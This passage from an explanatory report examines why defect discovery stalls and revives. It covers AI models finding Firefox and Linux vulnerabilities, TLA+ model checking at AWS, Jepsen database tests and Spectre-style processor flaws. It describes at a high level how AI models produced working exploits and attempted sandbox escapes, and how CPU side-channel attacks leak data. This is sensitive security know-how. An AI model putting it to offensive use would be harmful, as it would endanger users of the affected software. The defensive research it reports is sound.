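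The published lists of vulnerabilities are a poor substitute, because Mozilla changed how it compiles them. It used to group memory bugs found by its own staff under a few entries. Firefox 150 had three such entries, covering 316 bugs in total. By October, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) gave each bug its own entry.

The table's January and June figures come from Cybersecurity Help's bulletins *SB2026011359* (2026) and *SB2026061653* (2026), and those for Firefox 153 and Firefox 154 come from Mozilla's advisories for each release (2026). The October figure comes from a Turkish news report, Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*.

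| List | Date in 2026 | Entries | Internal memory bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January bulletin | 13 January | 16 | Grouped |
| June bulletin | 16 June | 42 | Grouped |
| Firefox 153 | 21 July | 63 | Grouped |
| Firefox 154 | 18 August | 58 | Grouped |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | One entry each |

Outside reports give a fairer comparison with August than the jump to 167, because the new rule applies to bugs that Mozilla found itself. The jump therefore doesn't show that discoveries tripled. Firefox 159 fixed 65 flaws reported by outsiders, two weeks after the previous release. Firefox 154 had 54 individual entries, mostly from outsiders, after a four-week gap. Fixes for outside reports were probably arriving more than twice as fast in October as in August, although one release is a small sample.

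For May, Mondoo's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 151* (2026) lists 155 references, many of them apparently links to individual bug reports. This suggests that the number of fixes was still well above its 2025 level, although 155 is not a count of vulnerabilities.

Mozilla also patched older versions of Firefox in October. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports 145 fixes for the long-term version based on Firefox 153 and 80 for the one based on Firefox 115, which came out in July 2023. The lists of fixes for different versions normally overlap heavily. If these do, nearly half of the 167 flaws were already in Firefox in 2023 and were still there when Mythos Preview searched it in early 2026. Mozilla may have known about some of them for months before shipping a fix, but the search missed the rest.

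OpenAI reported 41 of the 167. In its advisory, Mozilla credits 34 of these to Codex Security, OpenAI's program for finding vulnerabilities, and seven to Amy Burnett, an OpenAI researcher. In November OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, and said the model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. The 81 may include some of the 41, so adding the two figures could count some flaws twice.

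OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has partly confirmed this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said the model had found new high-severity flaws even after Mozilla had strengthened the browser using several generations of models. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* adds that the model showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought.

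OpenAI's larger claims about Linux need more checking. It said GPT-6 Cyber had produced working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, compared with 166 for an earlier model using the same search tool. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers. Sending a report is weaker evidence than a maintainer accepting it. A flaw that an earlier OpenAI model found in Google's Chrome browser is better confirmed, because Google patched it in July (The Hacker News, 2026).

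### Are the defects finite?

In its April announcement, Mozilla wrote, "The defects are finite," and predicted that defenders would eventually be able to find them all. It reasoned that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that others could understand it, which limits how strange its bugs can be. If models can cheaply find every kind of bug that human experts can, attackers lose the advantage of being able to spend months looking for a single flaw.

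Any one version of Firefox surely has a finite number of defects, but a testing method can still miss many of them, as the old method missed 305 in the 400-fault program. The April results included no estimate of how many defects remained in Firefox. Mozilla didn't claim to have found them all, and in May it said there were still more to find.

Successive models have kept finding more vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22, Mythos Preview then found 271, and GPT-6 Cyber apparently found 81 after that. Similarly, after Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD, OpenAI reported a 23-year-old memory fault in the kernel, according to Anti-Abuse, though Anthropic may already have found it without disclosing it.

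The fall from 271 to 81 is weak evidence that Firefox is running out of faults. The 81 include only high-severity flaws, so the comparable figure for Mythos Preview is 180. The searches also involved different teams and probably different amounts of computing, and Mozilla fixed other bugs between them. A more useful test would run the old and new models on the same version of Firefox with the same amount of computing. If the new model found almost nothing that the old one missed, Mozilla would have better reason to think the faults were running out.

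Firefox also keeps changing, so its developers can add faults while the models remove them. Mozilla planned to scan each change as programmers submitted it. It warned that AI-written code might become too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improved.

The models tried many times and failed to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Researchers had previously escaped this way, and Mozilla had responded by making prototypes unchangeable by default in the more privileged part of the browser. Its logs showed that this change stopped the models' attempts.

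## What do formal specifications and injected faults reveal in running distributed systems?

A tester can usually reproduce a fault in a compiler or a video decoder by running it on the same file again. Faults are harder to reproduce in a distributed system, a group of computers that exchange messages to provide one service. The system can handle the same requests a million times and then lose data because a computer crashed while a message was delayed.

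Ordinary tests miss such faults because events can happen in so many orders. If three computers each carry out ten steps, the steps can interleave in 30!/(10!)³ ways, or about 5.6 trillion. If just one of those orders triggered a fault and all were equally likely, a team running 1,000 tests a second would need about 176 years on average to find it. Most real faults occur in many orders, which makes them easier to find. But on a quiet test network, messages tend to arrive in the same few orders, so repeating a test adds little.

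Customers run into rare orderings of events much sooner than tests do. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues warned in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that people are bad at judging how often "extremely rare" combinations of events occur in very busy systems. Amazon's storage service S3 regularly handled 1.1 million requests a second, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request would happen about every 15 minutes.

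### Searching every order in a model

Since 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, have looked for these faults in the design as well as the code. They describe the design in TLA+, a mathematical language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed, and search it with a program called a model checker:

1. The engineer defines the possible states of the system, such as which data each computer holds and which messages are on their way.
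2. The engineer lists the transitions, meaning every event that can change the state. These include lost messages, crashes and restarts.
3. The engineer writes down a property that must always hold, for instance that committed data is never missing.
4. The model checker applies every possible transition to the starting state, then to each state that results, and so on. It stops when it reaches a state that breaks the property or has no new states left to examine.

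The checker tries a crash at every point where the model allows one, however rarely a crash would happen there in practice. When it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) applies the method to an AWS outage. A planner issued successive plans for DNS records, and two programs called enactors put the plans into effect and deleted old ones. An enactor should never delete the plan in effect, but the model allowed the following sequence, in which the plan numbers are only labels.

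| Step | Enactor 1 | Enactor 2 | Plan in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Picks up plan 1, then stalls | | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Still stalled | Applies plan 2 and cleans up, but plan 1 is too recent to delete | 2 |
| 3 | Still stalled | Applies plan 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Applies plan 1 | | 1 |
| 5 | | Cleans up again and deletes plan 1 as out of date | None |

The fault can occur when newer plans arrive between checking a plan and applying it. But this model came after the outage. To find the fault beforehand, an engineer would have had to think of modelling these particular programs and allowing a delay between those two steps.

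### The DynamoDB fault

DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012, keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who created its replication system, tested the code heavily on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. The system also went through long stress tests on real machines. Rath's informal proofs exposed several mistakes in early versions of the design.

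Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found that DynamoDB could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. The shortest sequence leading to the loss had 35 steps. If a random test had an even chance of choosing correctly at each step, it would follow that sequence about once in 34 billion attempts. Other sequences may cause the same loss, so the odds of finding it could be better.

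Rath was convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found this fault. Nobody can check that, but another case at Amazon allows a more direct comparison. A different algorithm had a fault that got past several design and code reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it, and the model checker found the fault in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a repair, but the checker showed that the problem could still occur if events happened in a different order. A stronger repair passed the check. Munteanu already knew there was a fault, which probably helped him decide what to include in the model.

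By 2015, Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. They reported that it had been valuable on all ten, by revealing faults or by giving the engineers the confidence to make a system faster.

### From the design to the running code

Code can be faulty even if its design has been checked. Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers usually ask how they can be sure the code implements the design correctly, and that the answer is "we do not know." Much of Amazon's later work, which Brooker and Desai described in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), is meant to narrow this gap between design and code.

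Many engineers struggled to learn TLA+, so since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language closer to ordinary programming. Engineers use it to describe a system as a set of communicating machines, each with its own states. In 2023 AWS added PObserve, which checks the logs of a running system against the P specification. AWS also uses deterministic simulation, which runs a whole distributed system on a single thread and controls timing and message order, so testers can choose an order and replay it exactly.

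AWS also injects faults into real systems, for example by making a server fail or pausing access to its disks. Amazon ran 733 such experiments on its shopping site to prepare for its 2024 Prime Day sale. The injected faults are disturbances the system should survive, unlike the bugs that testers sometimes plant in code to see how many they miss.

Some outages involve no logical error. A brief slowdown can make customers' programs give up waiting and resend their requests, which adds load and slows the system further. The system can stay unusable long after the original cause has gone. In 2015, Amazon's engineers knew of no feasible way to predict such failures from a model. They have since turned to simulation, but Brooker and Desai say that the tools are still at an early stage and that these failures are among the main causes of cloud outages.

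### How Jepsen tests a database

Jepsen, a consultancy that has published reports on distributed databases since 2013, tests finished software from the outside by installing it on a small cluster of servers and sending it random operations. Meanwhile, it cuts the network between groups of servers (a partition), sets clocks wrong, or pauses or kills processes. It records when each operation began and ended and what it returned. A separate program then checks whether a correct database could have produced that history.

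Kyle Kingsbury tested a replicated version of the MariaDB database this way in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026). MariaDB claimed that the cluster ensured "no lost transactions". A transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect as a unit.

In Kingsbury's main test, each transaction read some lists or added numbers to them, and no number was used twice. Any later read of a list therefore showed which additions it contained and in what order. In one run, all the servers crashed at about the same time. Just before the crash, one list ended in 51, 53, 56, 57, 58, 71. After the restart, it ended in 51, 158, 159. The cluster had reported the five missing additions to its clients as committed, but they never reappeared.

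The main cause was a setting, recommended in MariaDB's documentation, that lets a server confirm a transaction before saving it to disk. The documented rationale was that a crashed server could always recover the data from another one, but this fails if all the servers crash together. Changing the setting made losses much rarer. Even then, a combination of crashes and partitions still destroyed committed data once every few hours of testing. Kingsbury thought this second problem was unlikely to affect real users.

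Other violations needed no injected faults. MariaDB's documentation also promised a degree of separation between transactions that rules out the following history:

- Transaction A read a list, found it empty and added 3.
- Transaction B added 6 to the same list.
- Every later read of the list began with 6, 3.

Transaction A must have come before B because A read an empty list, but B must have come before A because 6 precedes 3. Elle, Jepsen's checking program, treats each such requirement as an arrow from one transaction to another and searches for loops.

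All four problems in the report were unresolved when Kingsbury published it. He had reported in 2015 that the cluster could destroy or create money in simulated bank transfers, and he thought it would probably still fail that test. He did not test the cluster with slow networks, clock errors or disk faults this time.

### Four fuzzers with a blind spot

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transfers, had been tested much more when its makers hired Kingsbury. It had about 20 fuzzers, including a simulator that ran a whole cluster with failing disks, networks and clocks. Yet Kingsbury (2025) reported in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* that searches with more than one condition routinely left out results, even when every server was healthy. One search returned a single transfer when it should have returned nine.

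TigerBeetle keeps a sorted index for each field. To find the records that match two conditions, it moves through two indexes together and skips ahead in one whenever the other is further along. After a skip, it could stop as if it had reached the end of an index, and return only the records it had found so far.

TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why all four fuzzers that ran searches missed the fault. Two of them never combined conditions. The other two did, but their programmers had arranged the test data so that matching records always sat next to each other in every index, which made the answers easy to check. The program therefore never had to skip records, and these fuzzers could not trigger the fault. After the programmers rewrote a fuzzer to use random records and searches, it reproduced the fault easily.

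The simulator had a similar gap in its disk faults. It damaged whole sectors of a disk at a time, which made a checksum fail and started a repair, so it missed a bug that Kingsbury found by flipping single bits. Some of these bits were in unused padding that the checksum didn't cover. No repair began, and the server crashed when it later checked that the padding was still blank.

Kingsbury found only two problems that could make TigerBeetle return wrong information, and the second was minor. That is a good result for a database tested this way, and much better than MariaDB's. But Jepsen checks only the responses a database returns to its clients. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) points out that its simulator can also check each server's internal state, so each method can find faults that the other would miss.

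### Faults that were merely untested

A tester could expose MariaDB's first problem by crashing all the servers at once, without needing a rare order of 35 steps. A few months earlier, Kingsbury had found much the same mistake in NATS, a message-streaming system (*NATS 2.12.1*, 2025). NATS confirmed messages immediately but by default saved data to disk only every two minutes.

Simple faults like these seem to cause many serious outages. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems. Some were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost data or access. According to Brooker and Desai, the study traced 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures to incorrect handling of errors that the system should have survived.

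An ordinary test rarely runs the code that handles an error, because the error rarely happens. If a disk write fails by chance in one test in 100,000, a team needs about 100,000 tests to run that code once, but only one test if they make the write fail deliberately. Code coverage can help by showing which error-handling code has never run.

The 92 per cent figure probably understates how often rare orders of events matter. The study relied on failures that users had reported and developers had discussed in enough detail to analyse, and a failure that nobody can reproduce is less likely to be included. Still, a team that is finding few new defects can inject errors with little effort before it turns to a model checker.

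### Bugs around the proofs

Model checking covers a design for a system of limited size. Some researchers go further and prove mathematically that the code itself meets its specification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three systems with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or make them return wrong results.

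A passage that Faria (2017) quoted on a system-safety mailing list says where the bugs were. They occurred where the verified code met something else:

- The specification can be wrong or incomplete. If it doesn't say whether a request may take effect twice, a program that charges a customer twice can still satisfy it.
- The shim layer is unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system, network and disk. The proof holds only if this code behaves as the proof assumes.
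- Auxiliary tools check the proofs and build the program, and a mistake in one of them can undermine the guarantee.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. In most software, that result could mean that few bugs remained or that the method could not find the ones that did. Here the proofs give a separate reason to think that few or no such bugs remained. The bugs that Csmith found in CompCert were likewise outside the proved parts.

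Testing tools can be wrong too. In October 2026, Jepsen fixed a major safety bug in one of the workloads that Elle checks, although Kingsbury had used a different workload for MariaDB.

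## Why did processor flaws appear in such numbers after Spectre and Meltdown?

A proof covers only what is in the specification, and for more than twenty years the specifications of ordinary processors left out a whole class of failures. A processor's instruction set architecture defines the result each instruction must produce, but not the traces the instruction may leave in the chip's internal storage. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that let a program use those traces to read memory it had no permission to access. Nearly every Intel processor made since 1995 reportedly had both flaws, even though its instructions produced the right results.

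### Working ahead on a guess

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value to arrive from memory. If its next step depends on that value, it guesses, saves a copy of its current state and works ahead, which is called speculative execution. A right guess saves time, and after a wrong one the processor discards the results and returns to the saved copy, losing little compared with waiting.

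However, the processor may have copied data from main memory into a cache, a smaller and much faster store, while following the wrong guess, and it leaves that copy there. A program can time its own reads to find out what is in the cache. If a secret determined which data the processor fetched, the timing reveals something about the secret.

With Spectre, the processor wrongly predicts what a program will do next, for example that a number will pass a safety check. With Meltdown, a program asks for forbidden data, and the processor blocks the request only after later instructions have briefly used the data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) describes Meltdown as a failure to enforce the chip's own protection rules. Designers can block it by supplying a dummy value in place of the forbidden data. Spectre is harder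 to remove because it is a side effect of prediction, which makes processors fast.

### Why the old tests passed

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) says people had assumed that a processor's wrong guesses did not affect security, because the processor reverses their results. An ordinary test compares a program's result with the correct one, so a leaking processor passes. No particular set of cached data is wrong in itself, so to detect a leak, testers have to run the same program with two different secrets and check whether an outsider could observe any difference.

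Processor testers had probably triggered these flaws constantly, since any test in which the processor made a wrong prediction could leave traces in the cache, but they had no check that could detect a leak. Compiler testers, by contrast, had needed new kinds of program to trigger the faults they were missing.

There had been warnings before Spectre and Meltdown. Since the late 1990s, researchers had extracted cryptographic keys by measuring physical effects such as a device's power consumption, radio emissions or sound, which are known as side channels. Later attacks used cache timing and the state of the circuits that predict a program's next step. But these attacks mostly revealed what a program had actually done, so programmers could protect its secrets by making its memory accesses independent of them. Spectre makes the processor perform accesses that the program never calls for, and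 Kocher and colleagues pointed out that this undermined existing defences against cache timing attacks.

After reporting their results, Kocher and colleagues learned that Google's security team Project Zero had independently done overlapping work. Two more teams independently found a related flaw, Foreshadow, in January 2018. Separate groups probably found such old flaws at almost the same time because earlier work on caches and predictors had made the right question easier to ask.

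### The flaws that followed

The table lists some of the best-known later disclosures. The last column shows whether the flaw affected processors already on sale before 2018.

| Disclosed | Flaw | What it involves | In chips sold before 2018? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2018 | Foreshadow | Cached data from protected areas and other virtual machines | Yes |
| May 2019 | Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) | Data passing through small internal buffers | Yes |
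| July 2022 | Retbleed | Wrong guesses about where a function will return | Yes |
| August 2023 | Downfall | Stale data exposed by an instruction that gathers scattered values | Yes |
| May 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Predictions that cross from less to more privileged code | No |
| July 2025 | Transient Scheduler Attacks | Recently stored or cached data on AMD chips | No |
| September 2025 | VMScape | A virtual machine reading its host's memory | Yes |
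| August 2026 | TONTOU | A gap in the defences against Spectre | No |
| August 2026 | Spectre on RISC-V chips | The known Spectre types, in a newer family of processors | No |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Predictions left over from code that has since been replaced | Unclear |

Discovery has not levelled off. Researchers made at least eight separate disclosures between May 2025 and September 2026, including two not listed here.

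### Filling in a grid

Some of the later flaws came from a systematic search for combinations that nobody had tried. Canella and colleagues sorted Spectre attacks first by which predictor mispredicts, then by how the attacker trains it. There are four ways to train a predictor, because the attacker can do it from inside the victim program or from a separate one, and can use either the same branch (a point where the program can take different paths) or another branch that the predictor treats as the same one.

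Three predictors can be trained like this. Canella and colleagues examined them on processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, for a total of 36 combinations. Earlier work had demonstrated 14, and they tried the other 22 with all defences switched off.

| What the processor predicts | Already demonstrated | Newly tested | Worked | Did not work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the program will take a branch | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
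| Where a jump will lead | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Where a function will return | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Many of the 16 successes repeat one strategy on different makers' chips, so Canella and colleagues counted four new ways of training a predictor. They also listed the errors that can stop an instruction, tested which ones allowed a Meltdown-type leak, and found two new ones that did. One of these affected AMD chips, which many people had thought immune to such leaks. Division by zero and several other errors produced no leak, though Canella and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments might have failed.

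One entry in the grid seems to have become a practical attack nearly eight years later. Canella and colleagues had noted that a program could mistrain its jump predictor just by running normally. Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the research group VUSec had disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which affects software that generates machine code as it runs. When such software replaces code with new code at the same address, the processor may still predict a jump that suited the old code. The researchers call it the first practical "in-place" attack of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines*. Canella and colleagues also use "in-place" to mean training on the same branch.

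A grid can only show untried combinations of categories that its makers thought to include. For Meltdown-type leaks, the grid by Canella and colleagues had columns for whether an attacker could reach data in memory, caches or registers, but none for the internal buffers that MDS attacks exploit.

### Searching for leaks automatically

A tool called Revizor needs less guidance about where to look. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, built it around a contract, which is a written statement of what a processor may reveal:

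1. The testers choose a contract. It might allow an observer to learn which addresses a program reads in normal running, but nothing from wrong guesses.
2. Revizor generates a short random program and many random inputs.
3. A software model of the processor works out what the contract would let an observer learn from each input, and Revizor groups the inputs that should look identical.
4. The real processor runs the program on these inputs while Revizor measures changes in the cache.
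5. If two inputs that should look identical leave different traces, the processor has broken the contract.

Formally, a processor complies if, for every program P, every pair of inputs D and D′, and every internal starting state C,

Contract(P, D) = Contract(P, D′) implies Trace(P, D, C) = Trace(P, D′, C).

A program might read one address determined by x, then read another determined by y only if y is below 10. Two runs use the same x, but y is 20 in the first and 30 in the second. Neither run should make the second read, so both should leave the same trace. If the processor wrongly predicts that y is below 10, it fetches a different address in each run, and the traces differ.

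Oleksenko and colleagues ran Revizor on two Intel desktop processors and measured how long it took to find known types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | First disclosed | Average time to detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectre, wrong guess at a branch | January 2018 | 5 minutes |
| Spectre, read that runs ahead of an earlier write | May 2018 | 73 minutes |
| MDS | May 2019 | 6 minutes |
| Load Value Injection, in a chip with a hardware fix for MDS | 2020 | 8 minutes |

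These times make the tool look a little better than it is, because its designers knew about the flaws and set up conditions that could trigger them. Even so, random programs took about five minutes to expose a kind of flaw that had gone unreported for two decades. Oleksenko and colleagues explained that leaks show up in many different programs, so a tester needs to find only one such program.

The same processor could pass or fail depending on the contract. One of the Intel chips broke a contract that forbade all leaks from wrong guesses, but when the testers allowed leaks from wrongly predicted branches, Revizor found no violations in 24 hours. Loosening the contract also excludes known leaks from the results. When the testers added division instructions and allowed both known Spectre types, Revizor found new variants in which the time taken by a division affected the cache, though existing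 defences already blocked them.

Oleksenko and colleagues warned that a clean 24-hour run of Revizor "does not prove" that a processor has no leaks. The tool monitored only one cache, and its random programs might rarely trigger a leak that needs a complicated sequence of events.

It also ran all its test code with the privileges of the operating system's kernel, so it could not test the barriers between ordinary programs, the kernel and virtual machines. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended it to test these barriers in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*. They tested three Intel and three AMD processors for 88 machine-days and found four new leaks, with only two false alarms. They reported the leaks in June 2024, and AMD published them in July 2025 as the Transient Scheduler Attacks.

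Other leak detectors rely on templates of known flaws, and in *Phantom Trails*, de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues warned that such tools may fit those flaws too closely. Their detector uses no templates and works on a processor's design before it is manufactured. On an open-source design called BOOM, it took no more than 24 hours to find every Spectre and Meltdown variant known to affect that design, and it also found a new one.

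### Old flaws, new chips and incomplete fixes

The new definition of failure best explains why the surge began. The four listed flaws disclosed from 2018 to 2023 all affected chips sold before 2018, so new designs cannot account for them. A larger team checking only whether instructions gave the right results would have found none of them.

Interest in these attacks grew after January 2018, as Xiong (2020) noted in *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks*, and eleven organisations share the credit for discovering MDS. But many of those researchers came to the subject because of Spectre, so it is hard to separate the effect of having more researchers from the effect of the idea behind Spectre. Some recent processor flaws have little to do with Spectre or Meltdown. StackWarp, for example, lets the operator of a host computer tamper with a protected virtual machine, according to The Hacker News'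 *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

New designs and incomplete fixes seem to matter more in the recent disclosures. Of the six listed since 2025, only VMScape clearly affected chips from before 2018. But the list is a small selection, and researchers tend to test processors still in use, so they would report fewer flaws in old chips anyway. New designs had also caused problems earlier. In 2021 AMD reported a possible leak through a prediction feature in its Zen 3 processors, and Revizor found that one Intel chip let unfinished writes alter the cache, which several proposed defences had assumed was impossible. It did not find this behaviour in an older Intel chip.

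Fixes are often incomplete because of how people check them. Oleksenko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people usually confirmed that a published demonstration attack no longer worked, or relied on theoretical reasoning. A fix can pass the first check and still allow a slightly different attack. YARPGen similarly exposed compiler bugs that developers had only partly fixed. Canella and colleagues still carried out attacks that released patches were meant to stop.

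A single flaw in a processor can also require changes in many pieces of software, so anyone counting patches would see a much larger surge than someone counting flaws in the chips. In April 2018, an automated scanner flagged 736 places in the Linux kernel that might need protection from one type of Spectre, when developers had protected about 15. Many of the warnings were false alarms, but by 2019 the number of protected places had risen to about 120. Developers had also removed protection from 13 places, which Canella and colleagues took as a sign of confusion about what needed fixing.

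The TONTOU attack shows that a defence can contain its own fault. Intel and AMD processors clear or isolate the predictor's records before running sensitive code, but there is a short gap before they use those records. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack that can slip past Intel* reports that an attacker can corrupt the records again during this gap, which typically lasts tens of nanoseconds on AMD chips. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* describes this as a design flaw, because both companies' defences assumed that nothing hostile could happen during the gap. On one AMD system, the researchers obtained protected password data in five of ten attempts, at about five bytes a second. AMD released a patch, while Intel planned no further defences because it thought a real attack depended on too many conditions.

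The flaws found in RISC-V processors were of a known type. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major Spectre variants in processors from SiFive and T-Head, years after those variants became public. Software defences written for other processors do not transfer directly to these chips, so developers have to build new ones.

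## How much of a plateau comes from the testers themselves?

New methods that revived defect discovery in mature software often came with new people. Kingsbury brought Jepsen's tools to TigerBeetle, but he was also an outsider who had not written its fuzzers or chosen their convenient test data. A manager who credits only the tool may be overlooking the person. A team that has stopped finding faults may be tired, even if its method could still find plenty more.

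Tired testers give each test less attention. Testers who have become habituated to a product stop trying odd things with it or stop noticing odd results. When an experienced tester leaves, the team loses knowledge of how the product should behave and may no longer recognise some failures. A newcomer also lacks that knowledge, but may try things that nobody else on the team would.

### Five testers for two hours, or one for ten

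Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, measured how much another tester adds when the method stays the same. They added defects to those already in jEdit, a text editor, and asked 130 software students to test it by hand. One year's class of 79 had two hours to test a set of features. The next year's class of 51 tested the same features for as long as they liked, an average of 9.87 hours. The students worked alone, and Mäntylä and Itkonen later combined their reports into thousands of random groups to see what groups of different sizes would have found.

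| Testers | Hours each | Total hours | Different defects found, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 19.3 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 40.9 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 395 | 44.4 |

Five people with two hours each found 71 per cent more defects than one person with almost ten hours. Someone watching only the single tester would have seen discovery nearly stop at about 11 defects, even though the students together found about 54. Both classes used the same testing techniques, so the techniques could uncover many more defects than one person found with them.

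Testers found many of the same defects. A second tester working for two hours reported about 7.6 defects, about 3.1 of which the first had already found. If every defect had been equally easy to find, the overlap would have been only about one, so some defects must have been obvious to many testers. (Statisticians can use such overlaps to estimate how many defects remain.) The tenth tester found only about one new defect and between five and ten duplicates. Even after forty testers, another tester working for two hours would have found 0.3 new defects on average.

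The students with unlimited time could rest when they liked, so fatigue is not the obvious explanation for their slow progress. But they worked unsupervised and reported their own hours, while the other class worked in a classroom against a deadline that may itself have made them faster.

An earlier experiment by Biffl and Halling, which Mäntylä and Itkonen discuss, gives some reason to think the deadline mattered. Its participants looked for defects in requirements documents without time pressure. One reader found 21 per cent of the defects in six hours, and three readers found 22.5 per cent in two hours each, so using three readers instead of one made little difference when the total hours were the same.

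Other experiments compared adding people with varying the technique. In an experiment on small programs by Wood and colleagues (not the Wood who studied Tandem), a single tester found 56.5 per cent of the defects on average. Two testers using the same technique found 72.1 per cent, and two using different techniques found 74.8 per cent, so nearly all the improvement came from adding a person. But Biffl and Halling found that once a team had at least five inspectors, mixing reading methods helped more than adding another inspector. Several people have usually examined the software by the time a team reaches a plateau, so the result for larger teams is probably the better guide.

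### What happens after a bounty hunter's first find

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Maillart and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne, using records up to February 2016. The title of their paper, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, refers to Eric Raymond's claim that open-source software benefits from having many people examine it.

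Within one programme, the chance that a researcher reports a *k*th bug falls roughly as k^(−1.85). When Maillart and colleagues counted each person's finds across all programmes, the decline was much gentler, at about k^(−1.05). For every 100 people who report a first bug, these formulas imply the following numbers:

| Bug reported | Within one programme | Across all programmes |
| --- | --- | --- |
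| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 28 | 48 |
| Fifth | 5 | 18 |
| Tenth | 1 | 9 |

Many people who stop finding bugs in one programme evidently go on to find them in another, so general exhaustion can't be the whole reason they stopped. Part of the difference, however, comes from how finds are counted. Someone who finds one bug in each of five programmes has five first finds when each programme is counted separately, but reaches a fifth find when all programmes are counted together.

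The decline also doesn't mean that a person becomes less likely to find another bug with each one they find. Within one programme, only 28 per cent of people who report one bug go on to report a second, but about 82 per cent of those who report nine go on to report a tenth. The people who get that far are probably unusually skilled or persistent.

Such a programme depends heavily on new participants. If the first formula held exactly, more than half of all reports would be a researcher's first in that programme. Maillart and colleagues also found that the number of bugs rises roughly as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers go with about 2.1 times as many bugs. Recruiting more researchers may not uncover bugs at that rate, however, because a programme with many easy bugs may attract more researchers.

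Reports also slow as a programme ages, roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. When a programme is ten times as old, reports arrive at about 40 per cent of the earlier rate. Maillart and colleagues point out that researchers have good reason to leave for newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remain. They had no record of the hours people spent looking, so they couldn't distinguish researchers who looked and found nothing from those who had left. A quiet month on a company's bounty programme may therefore mean that researchers have left, as program C's testers had when they moved to other projects, rather than that the software is secure.

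### Missing what one does not expect

Testers who are still working full hours may also become worse at noticing failures because they now see so few. The evidence comes from research on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

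Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations. Suppose that each image gives the searcher some amount of evidence that a target is present. The evidence varies from image to image, but on average it is higher by an amount d′, the searcher's sensitivity, when there really is a target. The searcher says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If c is the distance of that threshold above the midpoint between the two averages, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

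chance of detecting a target = Φ(d′/2 − c),

chance of a false alarm = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

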